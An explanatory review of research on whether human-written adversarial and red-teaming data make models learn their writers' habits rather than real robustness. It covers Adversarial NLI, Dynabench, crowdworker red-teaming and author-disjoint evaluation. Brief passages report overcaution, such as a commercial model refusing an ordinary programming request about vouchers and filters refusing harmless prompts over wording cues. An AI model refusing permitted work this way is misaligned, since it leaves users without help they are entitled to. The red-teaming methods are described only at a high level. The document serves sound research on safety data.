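# Whether human-written adversarial data teaches models their authors' habits or robustness

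## How people write attacks for training, and what learning a writer's habits would mean

Adversarial data are examples that people write to make a model fail, and that developers then use to train or test models. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a typical example is a message that tries to get the model to insult someone, explain how to make a weapon or ignore its operator's rules. A red-teamer writes such messages so that the developer can fix the failures they expose. A dataset's writer pool is the group of people who wrote it.

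Far fewer people write attacks for training than will later use the model. A few hundred writers may produce tens of thousands of attacks, and they have their favourite topics, tricks and turns of phrase. A model trained on their attacks could learn to recognise harmful intent, or it could learn to recognise those writers' habits. The question is hard largely because both outcomes can produce the same results on the developer's own tests.

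### The collection cycle

The procedure comes from outside safety work. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, wanted harder examples for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The worker immediately saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.

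Writers earned a bonus for fooling the model, but only once other people had confirmed the label. Two checkers had to agree with the writer, a third broke ties, and the team discarded statements on which the writer and checkers still disagreed. The team then trained a new model on the collected statements, including those that had not fooled the old one, and asked the writers to try to fool the new model.

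The model in the loop is the one writers try to fool as they write. A round consists of collecting attacks, retraining the model on them and giving writers the new model. *Adversarial NLI* had three rounds. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this cycle into *Dynabench*, a web platform with four tasks. For one task, hate-speech detection, they hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers.

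Safety teams use a looser version. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 US crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic, nearly all through Mechanical Turk. The workers' instructions were to chat with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". Before each attempt, the worker described the plan in one line. At every turn, the assistant produced two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each completed set of five conversations.

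There was no target label here, and workers decided for themselves what "harmful" meant, which made the labels harder to check. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement among them and the original writer was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two people can usually settle whether a statement contradicts a passage, but reasonable people differ on whether a chatbot's reply was bad enough to count as harmful, so some of the labels in safety data are noisy.

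Practice still varies widely. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human attackers. The human exercises lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of a security professional's time. Many researchers never meet the writers. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed twelve practitioners who had built their own datasets and ten who had used existing ones unchanged, adopting their creators' categories and assumptions.

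### What the attacks are for

Developers use the finished data in two ways. One is to train the assistant itself to refuse. Ganguli and colleagues used the workers' choices between replies to train a separate preference model that scores replies for harmlessness, then used reinforcement learning to make the assistant more likely to give replies that scored well. Here the label applies to the reply, but the assistant still has to work out from the prompt whether helping would do harm.

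The other use is to train a prompt classifier, a separate model that labels incoming prompts as malicious or benign. A classifier needs harmless prompts as well as attacks, and the harmless ones are often written by different people for a different purpose.

Both kinds of system can miss an attack or over-refuse, which means stopping a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A common cause is a wording cue, a word or phrase that triggers a refusal or an alarm regardless of the request's intent. If "kill" is a wording cue, a model refuses a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process but may answer a poisoner who avoids the word.

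### Four patterns that are easy to confuse

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Shortcuts in adversarial data have several origins that call for different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them from each other and from what a developer wants the model to learn.

An author habit is a pattern of wording or topic that is typical of one writer and irrelevant to the correct label. For example, one worker might open every attack with a story about a late grandfather, and another might always write about bank robberies. Removing either worker from the pool would also remove that worker's pattern.

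An artifact of the procedure would remain if the writer left, because the instructions, the pay or the target model produce it in everyone's writing. Feffer and colleagues reprint the instructions from a 2021 exercise at Meta, which told workers to avoid swear words and limited each message to thirty words. Attacks in that dataset should therefore be short and free of obvious profanity, whoever wrote them, and a filter trained on them could learn that attacks are short and clean. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues more generally that annotators' biases start in the instructions that dataset creators write. People also repeat what fools the target model, so the data lean towards that model's weak spots.

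Markers of a dataset's format arise later, when someone combines several datasets into one training set. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, draws on 18 public datasets, many of which hold only one label. All 520 prompts in AdvBench are malicious, while none of the 1,000 in a prompt-engineering collection from SoftAge are. BIPIA contributes 15,000 items embedded in emails, code and tables, 95% of them malicious. A classifier can do well on such a mixture by identifying which dataset a prompt came from, perhaps by its length or layout, without learning what makes a prompt malicious.

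The remaining features are real signs of harmful intent, which make a request harmful no matter who phrases it, such as asking for a working poison recipe. These signs are harder to separate from habits than the definitions suggest. Role-play might be one red-teamer's favorite technique and also one that thousands of other people will soon try. In that case the model should learn it, even though only one person put it in the data. So whether a pattern is only a habit depends partly on how people outside the pool write, which cannot be determined from the dataset alone.

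### The question in symbols

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) uses x for the text, y for its correct label and z for the person who wrote it. The model normally trains only on x and y, but x contains traces of who wrote it.

Let h be some feature of the text, equal to 1 when the feature is present. The share of attacks that contain it is

P(h = 1 | attack) = Σ_z P(z | attack) × P(h = 1 | attack, z)

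The first factor in the sum is how much of the attack data each person wrote, and the second is how that person writes. The feature is an author habit if the second factor differs between writers and if, once you know who wrote a text (z), knowing whether the feature is present (h) doesn't help predict whether the text is harmful (y).

In red-teaming data, the red-teamers write the attacks, and the harmless prompts often come from other people. The writer's identity then almost determines the label, so any sign of who wrote a prompt helps predict its label. It is also impossible to tell from such data whether the same person would have used the same phrase in an innocent question. Kiela and colleagues' hate-speech analysts avoided this problem for about half of their entries in the last three rounds by also editing the text as little as possible to flip its correct label. Each analyst's style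 then appears under both labels and no longer helps predict which one is correct.

Robustness has a matching definition. A model's overall accuracy is an average over writers,

accuracy = Σ_z P(z) × (accuracy on texts by z)

and the model is robust, in the sense at issue here, if this number holds up when P(z) changes, above all when the weight moves to people who wrote none of the training data. This is narrower than what "robust" means in ordinary speech. A model could pass and still fail on attacks in a new language, or on a technique that nobody had thought of when the data came in.

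### An invented example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a group of frequent writers produced 80% of the attacks in a dataset and that they use a certain marker phrase in 90% of them. The remaining writers use it in 10% of theirs. Benign prompts contain it 1% of the time. Now take the laziest possible filter, one that flags the phrase and looks at nothing else. Within the pool it catches

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

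or 74% of attacks. That is a respectable figure for a filter that understands nothing. Then the product launches, and the attacks come from strangers who use the phrase as rarely as the occasional writers did. The filter now catches 10%.

In general, if the frequent writers account for a share w of the attacks, the filter catches a fraction 0.1 + 0.8w of all attacks, so its measured quality depends on who wrote them.

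False alarms would give the developer little warning. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, about 99% of the prompts the filter flags are real attacks when the writers come from the pool, and this falls only to about 91% when the writers are new. Nearly all the damage comes from attacks the filter misses, and nobody has a list of those in deployment.

A real classifier would combine thousands of weak features, some of them genuine signs of intent, instead of relying on a single phrase, so its performance would probably drop less. But the example shows why training alone may not correct the fault. If one feature already classifies three quarters of the attacks correctly, only the remaining quarter can push the model to learn harder features.

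### Why an ordinary random split cannot reveal this

The standard way to test a model is to set aside part of the data at random, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part set aside. Say the invented dataset has 10,000 attacks and the developer sets aside 2,000. About 1,600 of those come from the frequent writers, and 1,440 of them contain the phrase. Of the other 400, 40 contain it. The filter catches 1,480 of the 2,000, which is 74% again.

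A random split draws the training and test sets from the same P(z), so the people whose habits the model learned also wrote the attacks it is tested on. A larger test set would not remove this overlap. With 2,000 held-out attacks, the sampling error is already about one percentage point, and adding more would only make the 74% estimate more precise. Geva and colleagues write that ordinary evaluation overestimates performance when an annotator's language correlates with the labels.

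An author-disjoint test addresses the problem directly by using only examples from writers who contributed nothing to the training data. Nie and colleagues planned for this from the start by reserving some workers, whom they called "exclusive", for the test set. The gap measured by such tests varies. In 2019, Geva and colleagues found a gap of up to 23 points on one question-answering dataset using BERT, a small language model. *Cascading Biases* (2022) reported almost no gap when the annotators whose data the model trained on were chosen at random.

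Testing a filter on writers who were not in its training data can still give misleading results, though. In the invented dataset, a developer who held out a few of the frequent writers would still measure about 90%, because the other frequent writers taught the filter the same phrase. Only a test on the occasional writers would show that the filter relies on it. A low score on new writers can also mislead, because their attacks may simply be harder. And if the phrase came from the instructions, every writer would use it, so no way of splitting the writers between training and testing would reveal the problem.

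That requires a leave-one-dataset-out test, in which a developer trains a model on all the datasets but one, then tests it on the one left out. The writers, the instructions and the format all change at once. This makes the test much harder but much less informative about causes, since a bad result could come from any of those changes.

Researchers disagree about how much models learn writers' habits in practice and how to fix it. Some think models do learn them, so scores on attacks from a small pool of writers overstate how well a model will resist attacks from other people. Others expect repeated rounds against an improving model to remove the habits, because writers in each round can exploit the shortcuts the model learned in the previous one. Still others think the collection procedure shapes the attacks more than the individual writer does. If so, new writers given the same instructions,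 pay and target model would write much the same attacks.

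## The view that models learn the writers

This view is based on how developers collect the data. A small number of people write most of the examples, and they write freely with a label in mind. Their habits when writing for a particular label therefore help predict that label. Training pushes a model towards any pattern that predicts labels, including patterns that hold only for the few dozen people who wrote the examples, so on this view models are likely to learn those people's habits.

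Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, argue that if one person wrote most of the abusive tweets in a dataset, a classifier may learn that person's style or favourite topics and predict abuse whenever they appear, which works on that dataset but fails elsewhere. They call this "author bias". *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020), a review of 63 datasets, makes the same point and adds that outsiders can rarely check for this bias, because only four of the datasets come with a full description of who wrote the content.

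### Guessing the answer from half the question

The first strong evidence came in 2018 from natural language inference. To build SNLI, a large Stanford dataset, researchers showed crowdworkers a sentence, the premise, and asked them to write three others, the hypotheses. Given the premise, one had to be definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should be right about a third of the time.

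In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It classified 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored 54% and 52% on the two test sets, against a baseline of 35%.

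Workers' wording varied with the kind of sentence they had to write. For a false sentence, they often used "nobody" or "no", or put a cat into a description of a dog. For a true one, they replaced "dog" with "animal". For one that was only possibly true, they added a reason or a purpose, which made the sentence longer. Half of all hypotheses with twelve or more words belonged to this last class.

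Models that saw both sentences also benefited from these clues. Gururangan and colleagues called a test question easy if fastText had answered it correctly without the premise, and hard otherwise. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. Its score on the hard questions was still far above chance, so it had learned something about inference, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated its ability.

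Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six of them. Its gains over the baseline were largest where people had written the hypotheses, and it gained nothing on three of the five datasets where people had only judged sentence pairs. This pattern is consistent with the clues coming from writing, but human writers cannot be the only source, because the model also scored 87%, against a baseline of 65%, on a dataset that software had generated from templates. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that language models also leave such clues when they write the hypotheses in place of crowdworkers.

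None of this yet shows that models learn the habits of individual writers. Almost anyone might use "not" to contradict a sentence. The SNLI guidelines also contained a worked example with the words "animals" and "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick", which Gururangan and colleagues think primed the workers. Any pattern that came from this example is an artifact of the procedure. The 2018 experiments show that models exploit the shortcuts people leave in their text, but researchers need to know who wrote what to find out whether any of those shortcuts are personal.

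### Three tests with the writers identified

Geva and colleagues had that information for MNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA, which covers science, and CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge. They trained BERT-base on each of the three.

| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share written by the top five | 53% | 70% | 22% |
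| Accuracy without writer ID | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with writer ID | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Change on unseen occasional writers, in points | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Their first test added the writer's ID to the text of each example. The ID would be useless if the writer made no difference. Accuracy rose on all three datasets. The gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and the gain on OpenBookQA probably isn't (p = 0.018). The gain on MNLI was the smallest, but it is almost certainly real because the dataset is so large. Knowing the writer therefore helps predict the answer, so a model could improve its accuracy by inferring who the writer is. But ordinary models aren't given an ID, so this test cannot show that they make that inference.

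In their second test, Geva and colleagues checked whether a model could identify an example's writer from the text alone. They trained BERT to attribute each example to one of the dataset's five most prolific writers or to someone else. They scored it by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of a writer's examples and is usually right when it predicts that writer. On CommonsenseQA, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. On OpenBookQA, the model reached 0.8 for the person who had written 24% of the dataset. On MNLI, it scored below 0.5 for all five writers.

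The third test measured how much accuracy drops when a model is tested on writers it wasn't trained on. For each dataset, Geva and colleagues chose five groups of five occasional writers. For each group, they trained a model on everyone else's questions, tested it on the group's questions, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 17 points on average. The largest drop, 23 points, is unreliable because that test set had only about 44 questions, so ten answers could account for it. The fact that accuracy dropped for every group is stronger evidence. On CommonsenseQA, two groups did worse and three did better, but the results varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence either way.

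### Separating habit from difficulty

Holding out one prolific writer at a time gave mixed results. On OpenBookQA, accuracy ranged from 13.5 points below the random split to 8.2 points above it. Some people write easier questions than others, which can hide a model's dependence on writers' habits or make a model look dependent when it isn't.

Geva and colleagues therefore added a control, moving 10%, 20% or 30% of the held-out writer's examples into the training set and removing other examples to keep its size constant. The model should improve quickly with these examples if it had failed because the writer's habits were unfamiliar, but barely improve if the writer's questions were just hard.

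Accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for all five prolific writers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It hardly changed on MNLI, which suggests that the writers there differed mostly in how difficult their examples were.

This control is the best evidence there is for the view, but it leaves some room for doubt. Geva and colleagues ran it only on prolific writers, while the consistent drops on OpenBookQA came from occasional ones. The model may also have learned about the writers' subjects. If a writer asks mostly about magnets, a few of those questions may teach the model something true about magnets, which is knowledge rather than a shortcut. The control therefore shows that these writers' questions differed from other people's in some way the model could learn quickly, but not that the difference was irrelevant to the correct answers.

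### Why collecting more from the same people does not help

MNLI doesn't fit this view well. Geva and colleagues suggest that it showed little effect because it is larger and less dominated by a few writers. It would help developers to know which of these two explanations is right. If the reason is size, they can address the problem by commissioning more attacks from their existing red-teamers.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives statistical reasons to think that this would not work. It begins with an ideal task in which no single feature of a text reveals anything about its label. If two labels are equally common, the texts that contain any given word should then be split evenly between them. The word "amazing" would not predict a positive film review, because people also use it sarcastically. This assumption is too strict for attack data, where the name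 of a nerve agent is some evidence of harmful intent, but it gives a baseline for measuring the effect of biased writers.

They model a biased writer as someone who draws examples from this ideal pool and throws some back. If an example contains feature i and has label 0, the writer rejects it with probability rᵢ and draws again. Nobody thinks people really write this way, and Gardner and colleagues offer it only as an approximation of the result. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 examples with the feature under each label. All 1,000 with label 1 survive, along with 1,000 × (1 − rᵢ) of those with label 0. Among examples with the feature, the share with label 1 is then

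P(y = 1 | feature i) = 1 / (2 − rᵢ)

With no bias this is 0.5. It rises to 0.67 if the writer rejects half of the mismatched examples, and to 1 if the writer rejects all of them. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so a dataset ten times as large from the same writers has the same expected bias.

What grows with size is the evidence. To test whether a feature departs from the baseline, Gardner and colleagues use the statistic

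z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where n is the number of examples that contain the feature, p̂ is the observed share of them with the label, and p₀ is the share one would expect without bias. Take a slight bias, rᵢ = 0.1, which moves the share from 0.5 to 0.526. In 100 examples z is about 0.5, and nobody could tell the bias from luck. In 10,000 examples z is about 5.3. A model trained on the larger dataset has much better grounds for treating the feature as informative, even though the writers are no more biased than before.

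Gardner and colleagues applied the test to all 28,000 words in SNLI, strictly correcting for the number of tests, and found far more suspicious words than earlier studies had. Many were ordinary words such as "for", "to", "there" and "near". They then gave single words to ALBERT, another small language model trained on SNLI. The words most tied to a label raised its predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the words least tied to it. For a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

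Adding writers is more promising than adding examples. If writers' biases are unrelated, one person's fondness for a word under label 1 tends to offset another's fondness for it under label 0. How well this works depends on how evenly they share the writing. Let w be the fraction of the dataset that each person wrote. For independent biases of similar size, a standard result is that the pool averages them out only as well as

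1 / Σ w²

equally productive writers would. The shares of the top five writers in the table are enough to put limits on this number. CommonsenseQA's 132 writers are worth at most ten equal ones, and OpenBookQA's 84 are worth about twelve at most. MNLI's 380 are worth at least thirty. This fits the contrast that Geva and colleagues found, although three datasets that also differ in size and task cannot prove that concentration is the cause.

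Averaging across writers removes only the biases they don't share, though. As Gardner and colleagues point out, a larger pool of writers would still reproduce any biases that come from their shared instructions.

### Two accounts and most of the hate

The datasets discussed so far did not contain attacks, so they probably understate how much models can learn from writers' habits in adversarial data. Every MNLI worker wrote sentences for all three labels, so a worker's habit helped the model only if it appeared more often under one label than another. In red-team data, different people often write the attacks and the harmless prompts, so any habit that distinguishes the two groups of writers can help the model identify attacks.

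Hate-speech detection provides an extreme example. One of its most popular datasets, which Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, contains about 16,000 tweets labelled as racist, sexist or neither. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete found that two accounts had written 65% of the hateful tweets. They calculated that a program that labelled every tweet from those two accounts as hateful and all others as harmless would reach an F1 of 0.87.

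Two published systems for detecting hateful tweets had scored 0.93 and 0.94 in their developers' tests. Arango and colleagues first corrected mistakes in those tests that were unrelated to authorship, and the scores fell to 0.73 and 0.80. They then split the data so that no account appeared in both the training and test sets, and the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.35. After this split, one system caught 15% of the hateful tweets and the other 3.5%.

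These people were posting their own opinions rather than writing on request, and few red-team datasets are probably as lopsided as this one. Authorship also overlaps with topic. Wiegand and colleagues found that the dataset's creators had gathered many tweets about women as football commentators. They also found that a classifier trained on the dataset flagged 70% of new tweets mentioning "football" or "sport", of which at most 5% were abusive. Some of the failure on unseen accounts may therefore come from how the creators searched for tweets.

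Arango and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by keeping at most 250 tweets per account in each class and adding hateful tweets from a second dataset. They tested the retrained systems on a third dataset. F1 on hateful tweets rose from 0.21 to 0.53 for one system and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the other, with half as much training data. They attribute the gains to the better spread of users, but the new training set also had different hateful tweets and a larger share of them, 42% instead of 32%. The retrained systems were also much more likely to flag any tweet, hateful or not. They correctly passed only 42% and 33% of harmless tweets, down from about 95%. The experiment gives some support for limiting each writer's contribution, but less than the F1 scores alone would.

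More recently, Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, trained BERT-base to detect hate speech, then tried to predict each text's author from the model's internal representation of it. They were right 88% of the time on tweets from the Waseem and Hovy dataset, compared with 84% using a BERT that had no hate-speech training. On Reddit comments, accuracy was lower after hate-speech training, falling from 41% to 40% with 25 users and from 25% to 22% with 50. All of these results are far better than always guessing the most frequent author.

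So the text contains traces of authorship, and BERT represents them before anyone trains it to detect hate. That training strengthened BERT's representation of the traces only on the Twitter data, where three accounts had written 97% of the tweets in the sample. This fits the view's prediction that models learn more about the writers when a few people wrote most of the data. It is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on the traces, since a model can represent information it doesn't use to make its decision.

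When data is less skewed, ignoring authorship can have very little effect on scores. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) compared a random split of posts with one that kept each author's posts on a single side. Letting authors appear on both sides raised F1 by only about 0.7 points. *Cascading Biases* also suggests that the effect can be small.

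### Whether larger models still do it

BERT was already small when Geva and colleagues used it, and current models are trained on so much more text that they might rely little on a crowdworker's quirks. Nobody seems to have repeated all three of their tests on a large language model with texts whose writers are known, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 address parts of the question.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) come closest to the first test in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on judgements by 2,614 people of how offensive, polite, intimate, safe or positive various texts were. Adding a person's ID improved predictions considerably, and by more than adding their age, gender, race and education did. Neither helped for people absent from the training data. But these people were rating texts that others had written, and the model had to predict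 each person's own rating, so an ID was almost certain to help. The result shows that a model of this size can learn individuals' behaviour when it has their IDs, but not that it can detect their habits in unsigned prose.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* on whether larger models rely on shortcuts in wording. They trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on artificial statements of fact in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. When a test question used the usual pattern for its subject, the models were right 92% to 94% of the time. Greater size did not help when the question used a pattern from another subject: the model with 1 billion parameters scored 42%, the one with 7 billion scored 51% and the one with 13 billion scored 40%.

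In that training data, though, the link between pattern and subject was perfect, and no writer is so consistent. The effect was smaller on an existing inference dataset, where using another task's template lowered accuracy from 61% to 46% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, but only from 84% to 81% for the much larger Llama 4 Maverick.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that the leading commercial models of late 2025 had also learned accidental patterns. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with an ordinary programming request that mentioned vouchers and invoices. Murray and colleagues could not inspect those models' training data, but they traced many such failures in Tülu 3, an open model with published training data, to unintended patterns in particular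 datasets.

The researchers found the failures through an automated search, so the examples are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter them. The regularities are also properties of whole datasets, which differ in source, format and purpose. A model that learns them might be learning a few people's habits, the instructions those people followed, or the layout of the file.

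## The view that repeated rounds against an improving model remove the habits

The workers who wrote SNLI and MNLI were not trying to fool a model, so a worker who found a quick way to write a false sentence could keep using it throughout the job. Supporters of repeated rounds see this as the real problem. If the developer retrains the model after each batch of attacks, a trick the model has learned to catch stops working, and a writer who earns a bonus for fooling it has to find another.

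Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) take this argument furthest in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They expect that over enough rounds the attacks will together cover most of what the task involves. They thought earlier projects, including *Adversarial NLI*, had run too few rounds (one to three) to show the benefit.

The invented filter that flags a single marker phrase shows how this should work. In the first round, 74% of attacks contain the phrase. If later rounds are just as large and nobody uses the phrase again because the retrained filter catches it, the phrase appears in 37% of all collected attacks after two rounds and 7.4% after ten. By then, a filter that looked only for the phrase would miss over 90% of the attacks in its own training data, so retraining would push it towards other features.

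That deals with missed attacks but not with over-refusal. Only 1% of harmless prompts contain the phrase, so it is still evidence of an attack, and the model may keep refusing innocent requests that include it. To correct this, someone has to write such requests and label them harmless. Repeated rounds will produce them only if the writers also look for innocent requests that the model wrongly flags.

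### Rounds of offensive and hateful messages

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, applied the cycle to offensive language. They trained BERT-base on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked crowdworkers for messages that the model would label safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. Each of three rounds produced 1,000 messages. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original model and the latest one. For comparison, crowdworkers also wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a model.

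Fooling the models became much harder. Workers could score up to five points by doing so, and their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 and then 1.6. The share of submitted messages that fooled the models fell from 74% to 31% and then 18%. On held-out attacks from all three rounds, the final model reached an F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a model trained on the 3,000 ordinary messages. This comparison favors the final model because its training data came from the same collection as the test attacks. Dinan and colleagues don't say how many workers took part, or whether the same people wrote the training and test attacks.

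The wording of the attacks changed too. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary messages, 2.6% of the first-round attacks and 1.2% of the third-round attacks. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from giving workers a model to fool, before anyone had updated it. The share containing the word "not" rose from 2.8% of ordinary messages to 5.8% of first-round attacks and 9.8% of third-round attacks, because negation confused the classifier. This frequent negation is an artifact of the procedure, and a later model could learn it as a shortcut.

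Dinan and colleagues then showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply. The model judged only the reply, so a worker could write something that was insulting in context but harmless on its own. The share of messages that got past the model rose back to 77%. Three rounds had made the model harder to fool with single messages, but they could not prepare it for attacks that relied on context, because the earlier task had not allowed them.

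The hate-speech project on *Dynabench* was larger and lasted longer. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) describe four rounds in which 20 trained annotators wrote about 41,000 entries for a RoBERTa model, a close relative of BERT, that was first trained on 11 existing datasets. The model's error rate on the annotators' entries fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. It barely changed in the last round, but Vidgen and colleagues point out that the annotators were also improving, which would hide some of the model's progress.

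*Learning from the Worst* also tested its models on HateCheck, a separate suite of 3,728 short cases that test for known weaknesses. Accuracy rose from 60% for the round 1 model to 95% for the round 4 model. But the suite isn't fully independent, because it shares two authors with the paper, and the round 2 annotators worked from a list of tricks that resembles the weaknesses HateCheck covers.

Unlike Dinan and colleagues' workers, who wrote only offensive messages, these annotators also wrote harmless texts meant to trick the model into flagging them, and this seems to have mattered. After round 1, in which 65% of entries were hateful, the retrained model caught 91% of the hateful HateCheck cases but correctly passed only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than before. The round 4 model, which had also trained on two rounds with almost equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries, caught 95%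 of the hateful cases and passed 93% of the harmless ones. In Dinan and colleagues' experiment, the safe messages came from a collection of small talk. Over its three rounds, the share of flagged Wikipedia comments that really were offensive fell from 85% to 71%, while the share of offensive comments that the model caught rose only from 82% to 86%.

### The habits that survived two rounds

The annotators' behaviour in round 2 is some evidence against this view. Vidgen and colleagues found many entries built on one template, the name of a group followed by an insult, and had to ban templates. In discussions, the annotators explained that they had used templates partly to cover many groups and partly to exploit the model's weaknesses as fully as possible. The second reason makes sense because the model didn't change until a round was over, thousands of entries later, so a trick that worked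 on the first day kept working.

After the same round, they held out some annotators' entries from training, and performance "dropped substantially". Two rounds against an improving model had evidently not removed its dependence on particular writers. From then on, they used test sets in which about half of the entries came from annotators with no entries in the training data.

Their development sets contain only familiar annotators, so comparing development and test scores roughly shows how the dependence on those annotators changed. For a model trained on all four rounds, the F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was lower on the test set than on the development set by 2.4 points for round 1, 8.1 for round 2, 0.2 for round 3 and 2.8 for round 4. Only half of each test set came from new annotators, so the drop on their entries alone was probably about twice as large. Each round had between one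 and four new annotators, so some of the variation between rounds may only reflect how hard their particular entries were.

The large gap appeared in the round with the templates and shrank after they were banned. At the same time, annotators were told to base their entries on real hateful posts. The improvement could therefore come from these rules as easily as from the improving model. Half of the entries from round 2 onwards were also small edits that annotators wrote without seeing the model's verdict, so the verdicts could not directly shape those edits.

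Neither project tested the full argument, because neither paid writers for success. The points in the 2019 experiment had no cash value, and Vidgen and colleagues paid £16 an hour.

### Twenty rounds with a control group

Wallace and colleagues did pay for success, and they are the only ones of the three who compared an updated model with a fixed one. Twenty rounds at the usual scale would have taken years, so they shrank the task to ten paragraphs from out-of-copyright books, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever, the death of Socrates and a crooked baseball owner. A worker received one paragraph and wrote ten statements that either followed from it or didn't.

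Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the statements in three separate groups. The first group had no model. The second saw a fixed model's prediction after each statement, and the third saw the prediction of a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. In the second and third groups, workers earned a bonus for each statement that fooled the model and passed a check by other workers. Each group wrote 550 statements a round, and a round took about a day. Both models started as the same RoBERTa-large, already trained on SNLI, MNLI and a third inference dataset.

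For the final test, three of the researchers and five invited specialists wrote 1,000 new statements about the same ten paragraphs, without a model in the loop. They dropped 21 that other people found unclear. None of the eight had written training data, so the test was in effect author-disjoint.

Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but then its benefit levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on the updated-model data had the highest accuracy, 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. The model trained on the fixed-model data came in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. Even after about 700 training examples on each paragraph, the best model made more than twice as many mistakes as people, who scored 93.2%.

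| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 115 | 104 | 121 |
| Statements kept after checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Statements that do not follow from the paragraph | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Accuracy of a model that never sees the paragraph | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of statements copying most of their words from the paragraph that do follow from it | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
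| Different words used | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs used | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement (lower is more varied) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that the updated model led people to write more varied and complex statements with fewer shortcuts. Their experiment is the best evidence for this view because it had a proper control, new people wrote the test data, and the advantage appeared only after more rounds than earlier projects had run.

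### What updating the model added

The table also includes evidence against the argument. A trick that fooled the fixed model on the first day still fooled it on the twentieth, so workers in that group had no reason to give it up. If updating the model removes shortcuts, the fixed-model data should contain more of them. Yet a model that never saw the paragraph did no better on the fixed-model data (69.3%) than on the updated-model data (69.7%).

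Part of the improvement over the ordinary data also comes from the label balance. Always guessing the more common label would be right about 58.5% of the time on the ordinary data and 54.6% on the updated-model data. Given only the statement, the model beat that baseline by about 17 points on the ordinary data, 13 on the fixed-model data and 15 on the updated-model data.

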